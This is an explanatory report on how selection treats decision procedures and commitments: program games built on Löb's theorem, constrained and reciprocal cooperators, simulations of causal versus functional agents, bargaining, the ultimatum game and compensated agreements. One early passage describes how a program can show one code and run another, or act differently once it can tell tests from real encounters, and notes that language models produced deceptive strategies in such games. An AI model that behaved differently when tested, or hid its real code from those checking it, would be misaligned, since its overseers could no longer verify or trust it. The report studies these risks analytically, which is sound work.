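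One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each has to prove that the other finds a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem therefore guarantees that a proof exists.

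Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, tested how such programs fare under selection. They matched eight programs at random and let their shares change by the replicator dynamics. All the simulated populations started from a random mix of the eight and ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

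In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with more trusting programs, including one that always cooperates. These programs all cooperate with one another and earn the same, so selection does not favour DupocBot while there are no defectors. Chance could therefore raise the share of unconditional cooperators enough for a defector to invade. At the standard payoffs, if a share u of the population always cooperates and the rest run DupocBot, a rare unconditional defector earns 4 + 6u and everyone else earns 7, so the defector can invade if u exceeds one half.

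Duclaux and colleagues also let programs see less than their opponent's full code. Each program receives a signal that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faces, and it cooperates only if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. In the version where the signal reflects how programs behave, programs that required 80% confidence ended in mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% for programs that required 50% confidence and 100% for programs that required certainty. These thresholds come from a small library of simple programs and could differ with another library.

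The signals in these simulations are also honest, but players can deceive each other even when they can read the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write programs for games of this kind over repeated rounds, and deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones.

Inspection fails more completely if a player can show one program and run another. A general result by Duclaux and colleagues covers this case. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes whatever action the player prefers, then the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. DupocBot's proof would still be valid, but it would be about a program its opponent isn't running.

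In program games, players can't display one program and run another, because the game itself runs the code they submit. Elsewhere, someone has to prevent this substitution, for instance a third party that runs both programs or checks that the running code matches the displayed code. If the check catches a substitution only with probability q, and cooperators trust whatever passes it, then displayed code is a mark like any other, and q must again exceed one half at the standard payoffs.

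Testing a program's behaviour instead of reading its code leaves a similar gap. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can change its program's behaviour unnoticed on all other inputs if its partner has seen only the program's responses to certain test inputs. Tests deter this only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real encounter.

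## What happens when causal and functional reasoners compete in one population?

Cooperators who recognise one another well enough can do at least as well as defectors, whatever reasoning leads them to cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier distinguished straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act with the highest payoff for themselves, from constrained maximisers, who cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. He argued that if people can partly read each other's dispositions and enough of them are constrained maximisers, it is rational for a self-interested agent to become one too, because that agent will do better.

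### Constrained maximisers and reciprocal cooperators

Let x be the share of constrained maximisers in a population that meets at random. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it takes its partner for a cooperator, and gets only 1, with probability q. In all other meetings both players defect. At the standard payoffs, the averages are

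- constrained maximisers: 4 + 3xp − 3(1 − x)q
- straightforward maximisers: 4 + 6xq

The difference is 3xp − 3(1 + x)q, so constrained maximisers do better only if

p > (1 + 1/x) × q

If nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than twice q, the same condition marked cooperators needed against rare mimics. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q, and if only a tenth is, p must be more than eleven times q. The same ability to recognise others can therefore be good enough for an established group of constrained maximisers but too poor for a new one.

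Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument. Even a constrained maximiser can exploit another by accident, if it mistakes the other for a defector while the other recognises it correctly. At the standard payoffs, such accidents raise the average, because the pair earns 10 + 1 = 11 instead of the 8 from mutual defection. If each recognises the other independently with probability 0.9, p in the formula should be 0.9 rather than 0.81, the chance that both succeed.

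Franssen also objected that the argument holds only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chose a disposition at once, nobody could take x as given. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that rational people would all choose constraint. It matters less for selection, which requires only types that follow rules and a payoff for each type.

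The philosopher Peter Danielson put such types into computer tournaments in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where his "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Each program could recognise its partner's strategy before choosing (Philipps, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, 1994). Danielson thought Gauthier's constrained maximiser too generous, because it cooperates with partners who would have cooperated anyway. He proposed a reciprocal cooperator that cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own, and exploits those who cooperate with everyone.

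With perfect recognition, the reciprocal cooperator gets 10 from an unconditional cooperator and the constrained maximiser gets 7. If u is the share of unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal cooperator earns 3u more on average, if it does equally well in its other meetings. But Philipps found a difficulty when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation is conditional, and neither can safely go first because the other would exploit it. If they end up defecting, they get 4 each instead of 7, and reciprocal cooperators then earn more than constrained maximisers only while unconditional cooperators outnumber reciprocal cooperators. Philipps suggested a default rule under which two players with the same rule cooperate whenever the rule leaves their choice open.

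Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson replied that straightforward maximisers live by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so a society that protects unconditional cooperators also supports the maximisers. His argument holds under the standard payoffs. Constrained maximisers, like the DupocBot programs, earn no more than the unconditional cooperators among them, so unconditional cooperators can by chance become common enough for defectors to invade. Among reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator gets 1 and disappears, and a defector that arrives later gets only 4. Philipps objects that the same argument would recommend eliminating careless people to deprive swindlers of an income. That is a good reason not to take moral advice from the tournament, but it doesn't affect which type spreads.

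In a later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Artificial Morality*, Danielson wrote that his early work had expected ethics to solve problems that game theory considers impossible, such as cooperation in a dilemma played once. He had come to think it was easier to discover which of many simple agents selection favours than to work out what perfectly rational agents should do. Selection may not favour just one of them, though. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, notes that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure.

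### Functional agents among defectors and cooperators

A functional agent behaves much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, since it cooperates with its copy and defects against partners who always cooperate. It does not need Philipps's default rule, because it treats the open choice as one decision that settles what both copies do.

Topper had functional agents compete with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represented causal agents. The population had 10,000 members, a third of each type. Each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time and otherwise named one of the other two types at random. A functional agent that saw the signal for "functional" calculated how likely the signal was to be right, and assumed that other functional agents who saw this signal would choose as it did. At the start it expected a payoff of 6.16 from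 cooperating and 4.3 from defecting, so it cooperated. It defected on either of the other signals.

These are the average payoffs in the first generation, by type of partner:

| | Against causal | Against cooperators | Against functional | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Causal | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperators | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Functional agents' advantage over causal agents comes entirely from meeting other functional agents. They do slightly worse than causal agents against everyone else, because they sometimes misread a partner and cooperate without getting cooperation in return.

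In each generation, Topper paired the agents 100 times. He then copied 1% of them, with high-payoff agents more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low-payoff agents more likely to be removed. He also reassigned 0.1% of agents to a random type. Over 750 generations, functional agents came to dominate. They also did well in six further runs with randomly drawn payoffs that still formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

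The accuracy of the signal mattered more. At 60% and below, functional agents always defected and spread at the same rate as causal agents. At about 65% they began to cooperate and win. Topper's formula explains this threshold. Cooperating lowers a functional agent's payoff by 3, and adds 6 only if the partner is functional and has also read it correctly. It therefore cooperates only when the signal's accuracy, multiplied by the probability that a partner with this signal is functional, exceeds one half. With three equally common types, this requires an accuracy of about 71%. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types each make up half the population, 64% is enough. Both figures are about twice the accuracy of a random guess among three types, though Topper describes the requirement as a modestly better than chance ability to read others.

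Topper also started a population with a large causal majority, and functional agents eventually dominated. They began cooperating when the two types were about equally common. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. He concluded that, of the two, only a causal population is open to invasion.

Mutation as well as selection helped the functional agents spread. While functional agents defect, they earn exactly what causal agents earn, so selection favours neither type. Mutation reassigns agents at random, which takes more agents from the common type than from the rare one and so pushes the two towards equal numbers whatever they earn. In this run it raised the functional agents' share to the point where cooperation became worthwhile, and only then did selection favour them. The run is also hard to reconcile with a 90% accurate signal. At that accuracy, Topper's formula has functional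 agents cooperating once they exceed about 6.5% of the population, so a minority of one in ten should have spread without any mutation. If cooperation began only when the two types were about equally common, that would fit an accuracy of about 65%.

### Removing the signal

Topper argues that functional agents can do better than causal agents in this set-up but never worse. He reasons that they cooperate only when they expect more from cooperating than from defecting, and otherwise behave just like causal agents. Removing the signal tests this claim. The following calculation is this report's, not Topper's.

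Suppose that a share x of the population treats its choice as shared with everyone who reasons the same way, and that the rest are causal. Nobody can tell the types apart. Hofstadter's superrational players reason like this. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains that their choices are linked only because they apply the same logic to the same assumptions, without any telepathy. In a mixed population the link covers only the share x. The average payoffs are

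- functional agents, if they cooperate: 7x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 + 6x
- functional agents, if they defect: 4
- causal agents, if functional agents cooperate: 10x + 4 × (1 − x) = 4 + 6x

Functional agents cooperate when 1 + 6x exceeds 4, which happens when their share of the population, x, is more than half. Each then earns 3 less than a causal agent, as cooperators always do under random meeting. At x = 0.8, functional agents earn 5.8 and causal agents earn 8.8.

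The functional share therefore falls. If it changes in small steps, it stops falling at one half, where functional agents start to defect and selection no longer favors either type. If whole generations are replaced at once, the share can fall below one half. For example, a share of 90% drops to 86%, 80%, 73%, 64%, 52% and then 38%, and stays there. Everyone then earns 4. Below one half, chance and mutation can move the share in either direction, but selection reverses any rise above that level.

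Functional agents are right that they do better by cooperating. At x = 0.8 they get 5.8, whereas they would get 4 if they all defected. Topper's argument compares what functional agents earn with what they would have earned by choosing differently, but selection depends on how their earnings compare with those of causal agents in the same population. The functional agents' cooperation raises the causal agents' payoff more than their own. This does not settle whether the functional procedure is rational.

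The agents' goal also matters. In a population of fixed size, an agent's expected number of successors is its payoff divided by the population average. For cooperating functional agents this is (1 + 6x) / (4 + 3x), which is below 1 whenever causal agents are present. Functional agents that cared about successors rather than payoffs would all defect and keep their share of the population. Topper's claim is true of these agents, because they would never choose a rule that left them behind causal agents when they could defect.

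### Can causal agents invade even with a signal?

Topper notes that in his simulation, agents in an entirely functional population still defect against partners whose signal reads "causal" or "cooperator", even though they are certain that every partner is functional. This behaviour turns out to protect them, though he would prefer agents with the same beliefs to choose the same act.

Topper's agents decide separately for each signal, whereas a functional agent in the strict sense chooses its responses to all the signals at once. Suppose that only functional and causal agents remain, that signals are 90% accurate, and that functional agents already cooperate with partners who don't look causal. Should they cooperate with those who do? A functional partner looks causal 5% of the time and a causal partner 90% of the time. Extending the rule would therefore take 3 from each functional agent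 in a share 0.05x + 0.9(1 − x) of its meetings. It would also bring 6 in a share 0.05x, when functional partners misread the agent in the same way. The total change is

3 × 0.05x − 3 × 0.9(1 − x)

This is positive once x exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. Above that share, functional agents would cooperate whatever the signal, and a causal agent would again earn 3 more than they do. Selection would then reduce the functional share to about 95%, where functional agents stop helping partners who look causal and regain the advantage. The population would settle at roughly one causal agent for every eighteen functional ones.

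This calculation, also the present author's, gives a lasting mix of causal and functional reasoners, whereas Topper found that one type almost completely took over. It assumes that agents know the population shares exactly and want the highest payoff for themselves. The share at which the mix settles depends on the accuracy of the signal, and returns to one half if the signal is removed. All of these figures also assume honest signals, so they leave out mimics that would learn to pass as functional reasoners.

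### Predictors and guessing games

Functional agents do not face this problem when they play against a predictor instead of one another, because causal agents cannot benefit from their restraint. Topper had 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional, play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a small box holding 1,000, and a large box that could hold 10,000.

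Functional agents leave the small box when both are full and take it when the large box is empty, so they expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910. Causal agents always take both boxes and average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = 1,100. The functional agents took over within 100 generations. Even a population that began as entirely causal, where functional agents could first appear only by mutation, reached the same composition after 200 generations.

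The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. Leaving the small box is worthwhile if it holds less than 2 − 1/a times the amount in the large box, where a is the predictor's accuracy. With boxes of 1,000 and 10,000, an accuracy of 53% is enough. When this condition fails, functional agents take both boxes too, so selection favors neither type. Topper also ran six simulations with random payoffs and random accuracies above one half. Functional agents quickly dominated three of them, the lowest accuracy among those three being about 69%.

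The game has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Topper calculates that if the driver can spot a lie 70% of the time, death is valued at −1,000,000 and the fare is 1,000, an agent disposed to pay expects −300,700 and one disposed to refuse expects −700,000. These results count against causal reasoning only if agents do meet such predictors and no agent can commit in advance at little loss to itself.

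Topper's remaining game is a version of the Keynesian beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and guesses closer to two thirds of the average earn higher payoffs. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of random guessers, causal agents and functional agents. Functional agents guessed 21.05, exactly on target, while causal agents guessed 23.68. After 50 generations the random guessers had largely gone, leaving 78% functional agents and 22% causal agents. A population that began with 80% causal agents reached the same proportions after 750 generations.

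This mix persists because, once there are no random guessers, causal and functional agents both guess zero and earn the same. Mutation keeps bringing in a few random guessers, which gives functional agents a small advantage, but it also removes more agents from the more common type. When Topper removed both mutation and the random guessers, the two types were evenly matched.

The causal agents made early errors because Topper had them ignore the other causal agents when estimating the average, not because they followed causal decision theory. He acknowledges that this makes their behaviour rather shallow. A causal agent can predict what others like it will guess without thinking that its own guess affects theirs. If the causal agents had done so, everyone except the random guessers would have guessed 20 in the first generation, and two thirds of the average would have been 20. With 10,000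 players, one guess hardly moves the average, so agents lose nothing by treating the others' guesses as fixed. The contest shows that ignoring part of the population is a disadvantage, but it is weak evidence about decision procedures.

### Where evidential agents would differ

Topper left evidential agents out of his simulations because evidential decision theory has problems and is unpopular. In the dilemma without signals, they would behave just like functional agents. An evidential agent that knows a share x of the population reasons as it does expects 1 + 6x from cooperating and 4 from defecting. It therefore also cooperates when x is above one half, and evidential agents then lose population share to causal agents.

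With signals, evidential agents might resist invasion better than functional agents do. An evidential agent conditions on what it has observed, so it uses Topper's formula as he wrote it, assuming that its act is evidence only about partners who have seen the same signal. It never cooperates with a partner that looks causal, however common its own type becomes. In a population that is 99% evidential, a causal agent earns 4.3 and an evidential one 6.7. The drawback is that evidential agents occasionally misunderstand one another, a problem that functional agents in the same position would avoid by cooperating with everyone.

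Evidential agents lose utility in common-cause problems. In Topper's version of the smoking problem, 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a certain gene, and 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it get cancer. Cancer lowers utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 5. An evidential agent estimates a 65% chance of cancer if it smokes, for an expected utility of −60, and a 26% chance if it abstains, for an expected utility of −26, so it abstains. Abstaining doesn't change whether it has the gene, so it gives up 5 utility each time without lowering its risk of cancer.

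If evidential agents replaced the functional ones in the first generation of Topper's dilemma, they would earn 0.7 more than causal agents per meeting. One smoking problem for every seven dilemmas would cancel that advantage. In a population that is 99% evidential, the advantage is about 2.4, and cancelling it would take nearly one smoking problem for every two dilemmas. Evidential agents with enough self-knowledge to use the tickle defence avoid the loss in smoking problems.

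The table gives the average payoffs of the three procedures. Percentages are the proportion of agents who treat their choice as shared, and the rest are causal agents. Where evidential and functional agents appear together, they assume they reason alike and send the same signal. The Newcomb rows use a 99% accurate predictor and boxes of 1,000 and 10,000. The smoking row gives only the gain from smoking.

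| Problem and population | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, everyone else always cooperates | 10 | 10 | 10 | no difference |
| Dilemma, no signal, 50% or less | 4 | 4 | 4 | no difference |
| Dilemma, no signal, 80% | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | causal |
| Dilemma, 90% accurate signal, 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 | no difference |
| Dilemma, 90% accurate signal, 40% | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | evidential and functional |
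| Dilemma, 90% accurate signal, 99% evidential | 4.3 | 6.7 | absent | evidential |
| Dilemma, 90% accurate signal, 99% functional | 9.9 | absent | 6.9 | causal |
| Newcomb's problem, any population | 1,100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | evidential and functional |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem, any population | 1,100 | 1,100 | 9,910 | functional |
| Smoking with a common cause, any population | 5 | 0 | 5 | causal and functional |

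## When does visible commitment pay, and does a mix persist?

Causal, evidential and functional agents all adjust to the partner they expect to meet, whereas a committed agent does not. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this can be an advantage in bargaining. A union leader who has publicly staked her job on a 5% raise can no longer accept 3%, so an employer who knows about the pledge must pay 5% or have no deal. If the employer would rather pay, the leader gains from having fewer options. She gains nothing if the employer has not heard of the pledge or has made a public pledge of his own.

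### A bargaining example

Suppose two agents have 4 to divide. Two responsive agents split it evenly and get 2 each. A committed agent always demands 3, and a responsive agent that sees this takes the remaining 1, because the alternative is nothing. Two committed agents cannot agree, and both get 0. If a share x of the population is committed and agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

- committed agents: 3(1 − x)
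- responsive agents: 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x

A rare committed agent earns almost 3 while everyone else earns 2, so commitment spreads. Its advantage shrinks as committed agents meet one another more often, and disappears when half the agents are committed (x = ½) and everyone earns 1.5 on average. Above that share, committed agents earn less than responsive ones and their share falls, so the mix is stable, as it was for hawks and doves. At this mix, a quarter of meetings end without a deal, and everyone earns less than the 2 they would earn in a population with no committed agents.

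A causal or an evidential agent would play the responsive part here, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0 once the partner's demand is fixed. A functional agent would too, unless the partner's commitment depended on a prediction of how the agent would reply. In that case, refusing could be the better rule, because a partner who foresaw the refusal would have no reason to commit.

The outcome depends on the details of the encounter, as these variations on the example show.

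| Change to the example | Share committed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.50 |
| A clash leaves each side with −2 instead of 0 | 25% | 1.75 |
| A clash leaves each side with 1.2 | 100% | 1.20 |
| Responsive agents notice a commitment 80% of the time | 33% | 1.60 |
| Assortment of 0.2 | 25% | 1.80 |
| Committed agents demand 3.5 | 75% | 0.88 |
| Committed agents recognise one another and split evenly | 100% | 2.00 |

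A more damaging clash makes everyone better off, because fewer agents can then gain from commitment. If a clash gives each agent more than the 1 it would get by yielding, commitment takes over the population, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. In the row on noticing, a responsive agent that misses the commitment is assumed to ask for 2, so the deal fails. Commitment then spreads only if partners notice it more than two thirds of the time. Assortment makes committed agents meet each other more often, and they disappear when it reaches one third.

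In the last row, committed agents earn 3 − x and responsive agents 2 − x, so committed agents take over from any starting share. Visible types do not guarantee such a good outcome, though. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, built a general model of players who condition their behaviour on a partner's observable type. They found that earlier examples suggesting this could lead selection away from Nash equilibria or destabilise inefficient ones were not robust. In their model, inefficient equilibria can be weakly stable and efficient ones unstable.

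### Obstinate and responsive bargainers

If demands can evolve, nothing in the example keeps them at 3. In the half-and-half mix, an agent that demands 3.5 gets it from the responsive half and averages 1.75, while everyone else averages 1.5. An agent that demands 3.9 does better still. Demands therefore rise until the agents who yield are left with almost nothing.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a population of obstinate agents, whose demands don't depend on their partner, and responsive agents, who recognise their partner's strategy and adapt to it. When the amount to be divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an equal split. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, restate the condition for this outcome, which is that more than half the population must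 be obstinate agents who demand exactly half and the rest must be responsive.

The condition follows from what a greedy newcomer would earn. Let f be the share of fair obstinate agents. A newcomer that demands nearly all of the 4 gets nearly 4 from each responsive agent and nothing from the fair obstinate ones, so it averages about 4(1 − f). Everyone else gets 2, so the newcomer fails if f exceeds one half. A newcomer that demands 3 fails if f exceeds one third.

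The agents who protect the equal split are committed too, because they reject a bad deal even when refusing leaves them with nothing. A functional agent whose rule is to refuse unfair demands would do the same. But fair agents have trouble spreading when they are rare among greedy ones. In the half-and-half mix, a rare fair agent gets 2 from responsive partners and nothing from committed ones, so it averages 1 while the others average 1.5.

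Even an established equal split can break down. Fair and responsive agents earn the same as long as nobody is greedy, so chance can reduce the share of fair agents to below one half. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this over 50,000 periods with 100 agents who imitated more successful ones and had a small chance of mutation. With only obstinate types, the equal split emerged quickly and stayed. When they added the responsive type, one representative run kept the equal split until about period 25,000, by which time responsive agents had replaced many of the fair ones. A few mutants that demanded everything then did very well against the responsive agents and spread. The responsive agents disappeared, and the remaining agents could not agree with one another. Average demands stayed too high for almost 10,000 periods before fair agents took over again.

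Strong selection shortened these collapses. In one setting, all agents updated their strategies together every 50 periods. The average payoff, which is 0.5 if every bargain succeeds, was 0.297 when each agent copied the best of five randomly chosen agents and 0.46 when each copied the best of the whole population. Strong selection made the population uniform, so responsive agents had less time to build up among the fair ones and bad conventions did not last as long.

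Ellingsen's result changes when the amount to be divided is uncertain enough. Responsive agents then coexist with greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail. Suppose the amount is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6, and committed agents must fix their demands before they learn it. Two fair agents who each insist on 2 fail to agree whenever the amount is below 4, which is half the time. A responsive agent always reaches a deal with a fair one and averages 2, so responsive agents replace the fair ones.

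Greedy agents can then exploit the responsive ones, but uncertainty limits how much they can demand. Against responsive partners, a demand of 3 succeeds three quarters of the time and earns 2.25 on average, while a demand of 5 succeeds only a quarter of the time and earns 1.25. If demands evolve freely, the population settles with about a fifth of its members demanding roughly 2.7 and the rest responsive, and both types average about 1.9. Varied stakes thus produce a lasting mix, whereas a fixed amount would have allowed an equal split.

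### Preferences that work as commitments

An agent's preferences can also commit it, without a fixed demand. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on preferences through the choices they lead to. Alger and Weibull later used it for *homo moralis*. When partners can see an agent's preferences, they adjust to them. The payoff-maximiser in the shared fishery did this when it met a spiteful partner, and the employer adjusts to the union leader's pledge in much the same way.

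Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, argued that in almost every game, evolution does not justify the usual assumption that agents maximise their own payoffs. The published version (2007) shows that for almost any family of distortions of an agent's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the agent, so selection does not remove it.

Visible overconfidence can pay when the gain from a rival's response exceeds the loss from the firm's own departure from its best output. Suppose two firms sell the same good, and each earns its own output times (12 − total output). If both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm is overconfident and acts as if the 12 were 12.3. If its rival still produced 4, the overconfident firm would produce 4.15 and earn only about 0.02 less, because small departures from the best output barely reduce profit.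 But a rival that knows about the overconfidence cuts its output to 3.9. The overconfident firm then produces 4.2 and earns 4.2 × 3.9 = 16.38.

Selection increases this overconfidence until firms act as if the 12 were 14.4. Each then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, while a profit-maximiser among them would earn only 10.24. Selection leads to a single degree of commitment here rather than a mix, because a firm can be slightly overconfident, whereas the agents in the bargaining example could only demand 3 or yield. As in that example, everyone ends up worse off than before.

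If rivals could not see a firm's overconfidence, they would not cut their output, and the firm would be left with only the small loss from its bias. Heifetz and colleagues show that payoff maximisation need not prevail even when agents observe preferences imperfectly. Even a modest chance that a rival notices is enough to make some overconfidence profitable for the firm, because the gain from a small bias is proportional to the bias, while the loss is proportional to its square.

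*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that mutants using something like Robson's secret handshake can undo such results. Among the overconfident firms, such mutants would produce 4.8 against residents but 3 against each other, earning 18 instead of 11.52 when they meet. But a more elaborate strategy may take more resources to learn and run, and in some cases this makes the simpler preferences stable again. If the extra complexity lowered a mutant's payoff by 0.1, mutants would do better than residents only if they made up more than about 1.5% of the population.

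Payoff maximisers can also fail to take over for reasons unrelated to visibility. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), some agents inherit a strategy and others inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population. These optimisers may not drive out agents who inherit a dominated strategy. When the population keeps changing, the best reply to last period's population may be a poor reply to the current one.

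Whether a preference ends up in a mix can depend on when its holder must act on it. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* studies people in randomly formed groups who cannot see one another's preferences but adjust to how their group behaves. A preference for rewarding good behaviour survives only alongside self-interested players, while a preference for punishing bad behaviour either disappears or takes over the whole population. A likely reason is that rewarders must make a sacrifice whenever others behave well, while punishers do so only when others behave badly, which becomes rare once punishers are common. Rewarders can invade a self-interested population, and their presence then helps punishers displace every other type.

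### Threats in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer could keep almost everything. In experiments, most proposers offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders refuse offers below 30%. A responder who refuses low offers is committed in Schelling's sense if the proposer knows in advance that they will refuse.

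*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a version of the game that allows only a high and a low offer. For example, the sum might be 10 and the offers 4 or 1, with each player proposing once and responding once against each partner. "Reasonable" players offer 1 and accept anything. "Fair" players offer 4 and refuse 1. Two players of the same kind earn 10 each. When the two kinds meet, the fair player earns 6 and the reasonable one 4, so fairness spreads if more than 40% of these players are fair.

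A population of fair players can still be invaded, because lenient players, who offer 4 but would accept 1, earn just as much among them. Lenient players can become common by chance, and then reasonable players invade by offering them 1. Starting from any mix of the three types, the population ends up with only reasonable players.

The outcome changes if proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted low offers. If this lowers the average offer that lenient players receive from high proposers by 0.1, fair players earn 10.1 against lenient ones, who earn 9.9 in return. Selection then removes lenient players instead of leaving their numbers to chance, so fairness can last, and it spreads from a slightly lower starting share. If proposers lower the offer by 1, a starting share of 30% is enough instead of 40%.

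Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players whose offers and minimum demands could take any value. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted. They occasionally tested a lower offer. When no one learned about past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. When more players learned about each accepted deal, both rose towards one half.

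The equal split depends partly on a restriction in the model. Nowak and colleagues excluded players who would demand more as responders than they kept as proposers. Without this restriction, if proposers know exactly what a responder will accept, they evolve to give away almost the whole sum. The advantage then goes to whoever can commit first, so visible threats don't by themselves produce a fair split.

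A record of past deals can lead an agent to refuse low offers even if it has no disposition to punish. A causal agent that expects later proposers to hear what it accepts will refuse 1 now if it expects accepting to lose it more than 1 through lower future offers. Without such a record, it has no reason to refuse, though a responder that resents low offers would still refuse. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) reached a similar conclusion for a wider class of games in *Reward and punishment*. They found that neither punishment nor reward brought about prosocial behaviour by itself, but that reputation could.

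Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) explain generous offers without relying on reputation. Refusing a low offer costs a responder little, and even less on average if such offers are rare, so responders have less reason than proposers to correct their mistakes. If responders are noisier than proposers, learning readily leads to outcomes in which proposers make generous offers because they would lose more from a refusal than from being generous. The threat of refusal persists in these outcomes partly because proposers rarely make low offers.

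### Agreements with compensation

Commitments can also support cooperation when they bind both sides. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) let players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma propose an agreement before they play. The proposer pays ε to arrange it, and a partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, they don't play, and each gets 4 at the standard payoffs.

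Proposers compete with unconditional cooperators and three kinds of defector. Ordinary defectors refuse agreements, and fake partners accept them and then defect. Free-riders never propose an agreement, but they accept and cooperate if someone else does, and defect otherwise. Han and colleagues calculated that, at the standard payoffs, proposers beat each kind of defector in a contest that starts from equal numbers when the cost of arranging the agreement, ε, is below 2 and the compensation, δ, is above 3 + ¾ε. More compensation than this makes little difference, so the arrangement cost matters most.

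The limit on ε is 2 because of free-riders. With only ordinary defectors, it would be 6. With ε = 1, two proposers earn 6.5 each on average, because only one of them has to arrange the agreement. When a proposer meets a free-rider, the proposer earns 6 and the free-rider earns 7. But two free-riders earn only 4 each, so each type does better than the other when it is rare. Under the replicator dynamics, a large population settles at 80% proposers and 20% free-riders, all earning 6.4. At ε = 2, the split is even. Han and colleagues instead model a finite population that moves from one uniform state to another, and they find that when ε is small, it consists almost entirely of proposers most of the time.

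Proposers can also insist that a partner cover half of ε. Free-riders then no longer save anything by waiting for someone else to propose, and they still do badly with each other. The limit on ε rises from 2 to 6, and the required compensation falls to 3 + ¼ε. The population then ends up with only proposers instead of a lasting mix.

Agreements often need milder sanctions than punishment without a prior agreement. Han and colleagues found that when arranging an agreement or punishing cost a player about 0.05, punishers had to impose a loss of about 14 to get as much cooperation as agreements did. Punishment did better when the cost was high and proposers paid the full cost of an agreement, because punishment also deterred free-riders. Both approaches need someone to enforce the penalty. If proposers collect compensation only half the time, the agreed amount must be twice as large.

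*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* finds that a high arrangement cost is less harmful when partners meet repeatedly, because one agreement can cover many encounters. The most successful players propose agreements and keep them, but defect for the remaining encounters if their partner breaks one. Because partners sometimes defect by mistake, it can help to let them apologise by making a payment. However, *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) finds that if the payment is too small, players who accept agreements but don't propose them exploit the proposers and take over, which reduces cooperation.

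## What does selection leave open about problems that are rare or never met?

In the ultimatum game, lenient players could become common by chance among fair players, because nobody made the low offers to which the two types would have responded differently. Similarly, if two decision procedures respond differently only to problems that agents seldom meet, they earn almost the same, and selection barely favors either one.

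### An advantage of one in ten million

Suppose that one interaction in a million resembles Newcomb's problem, and that the better procedure raises an agent's fitness by 10% there and makes no difference elsewhere. Its average advantage, s, is then one in ten million. Under the replicator equation it would still spread, but it would take about 46 million generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. However, the equation describes an infinitely large population. In a finite one, some agents leave more successors than others by luck, so each procedure's share of the population also changes at random, which biologists call genetic drift.

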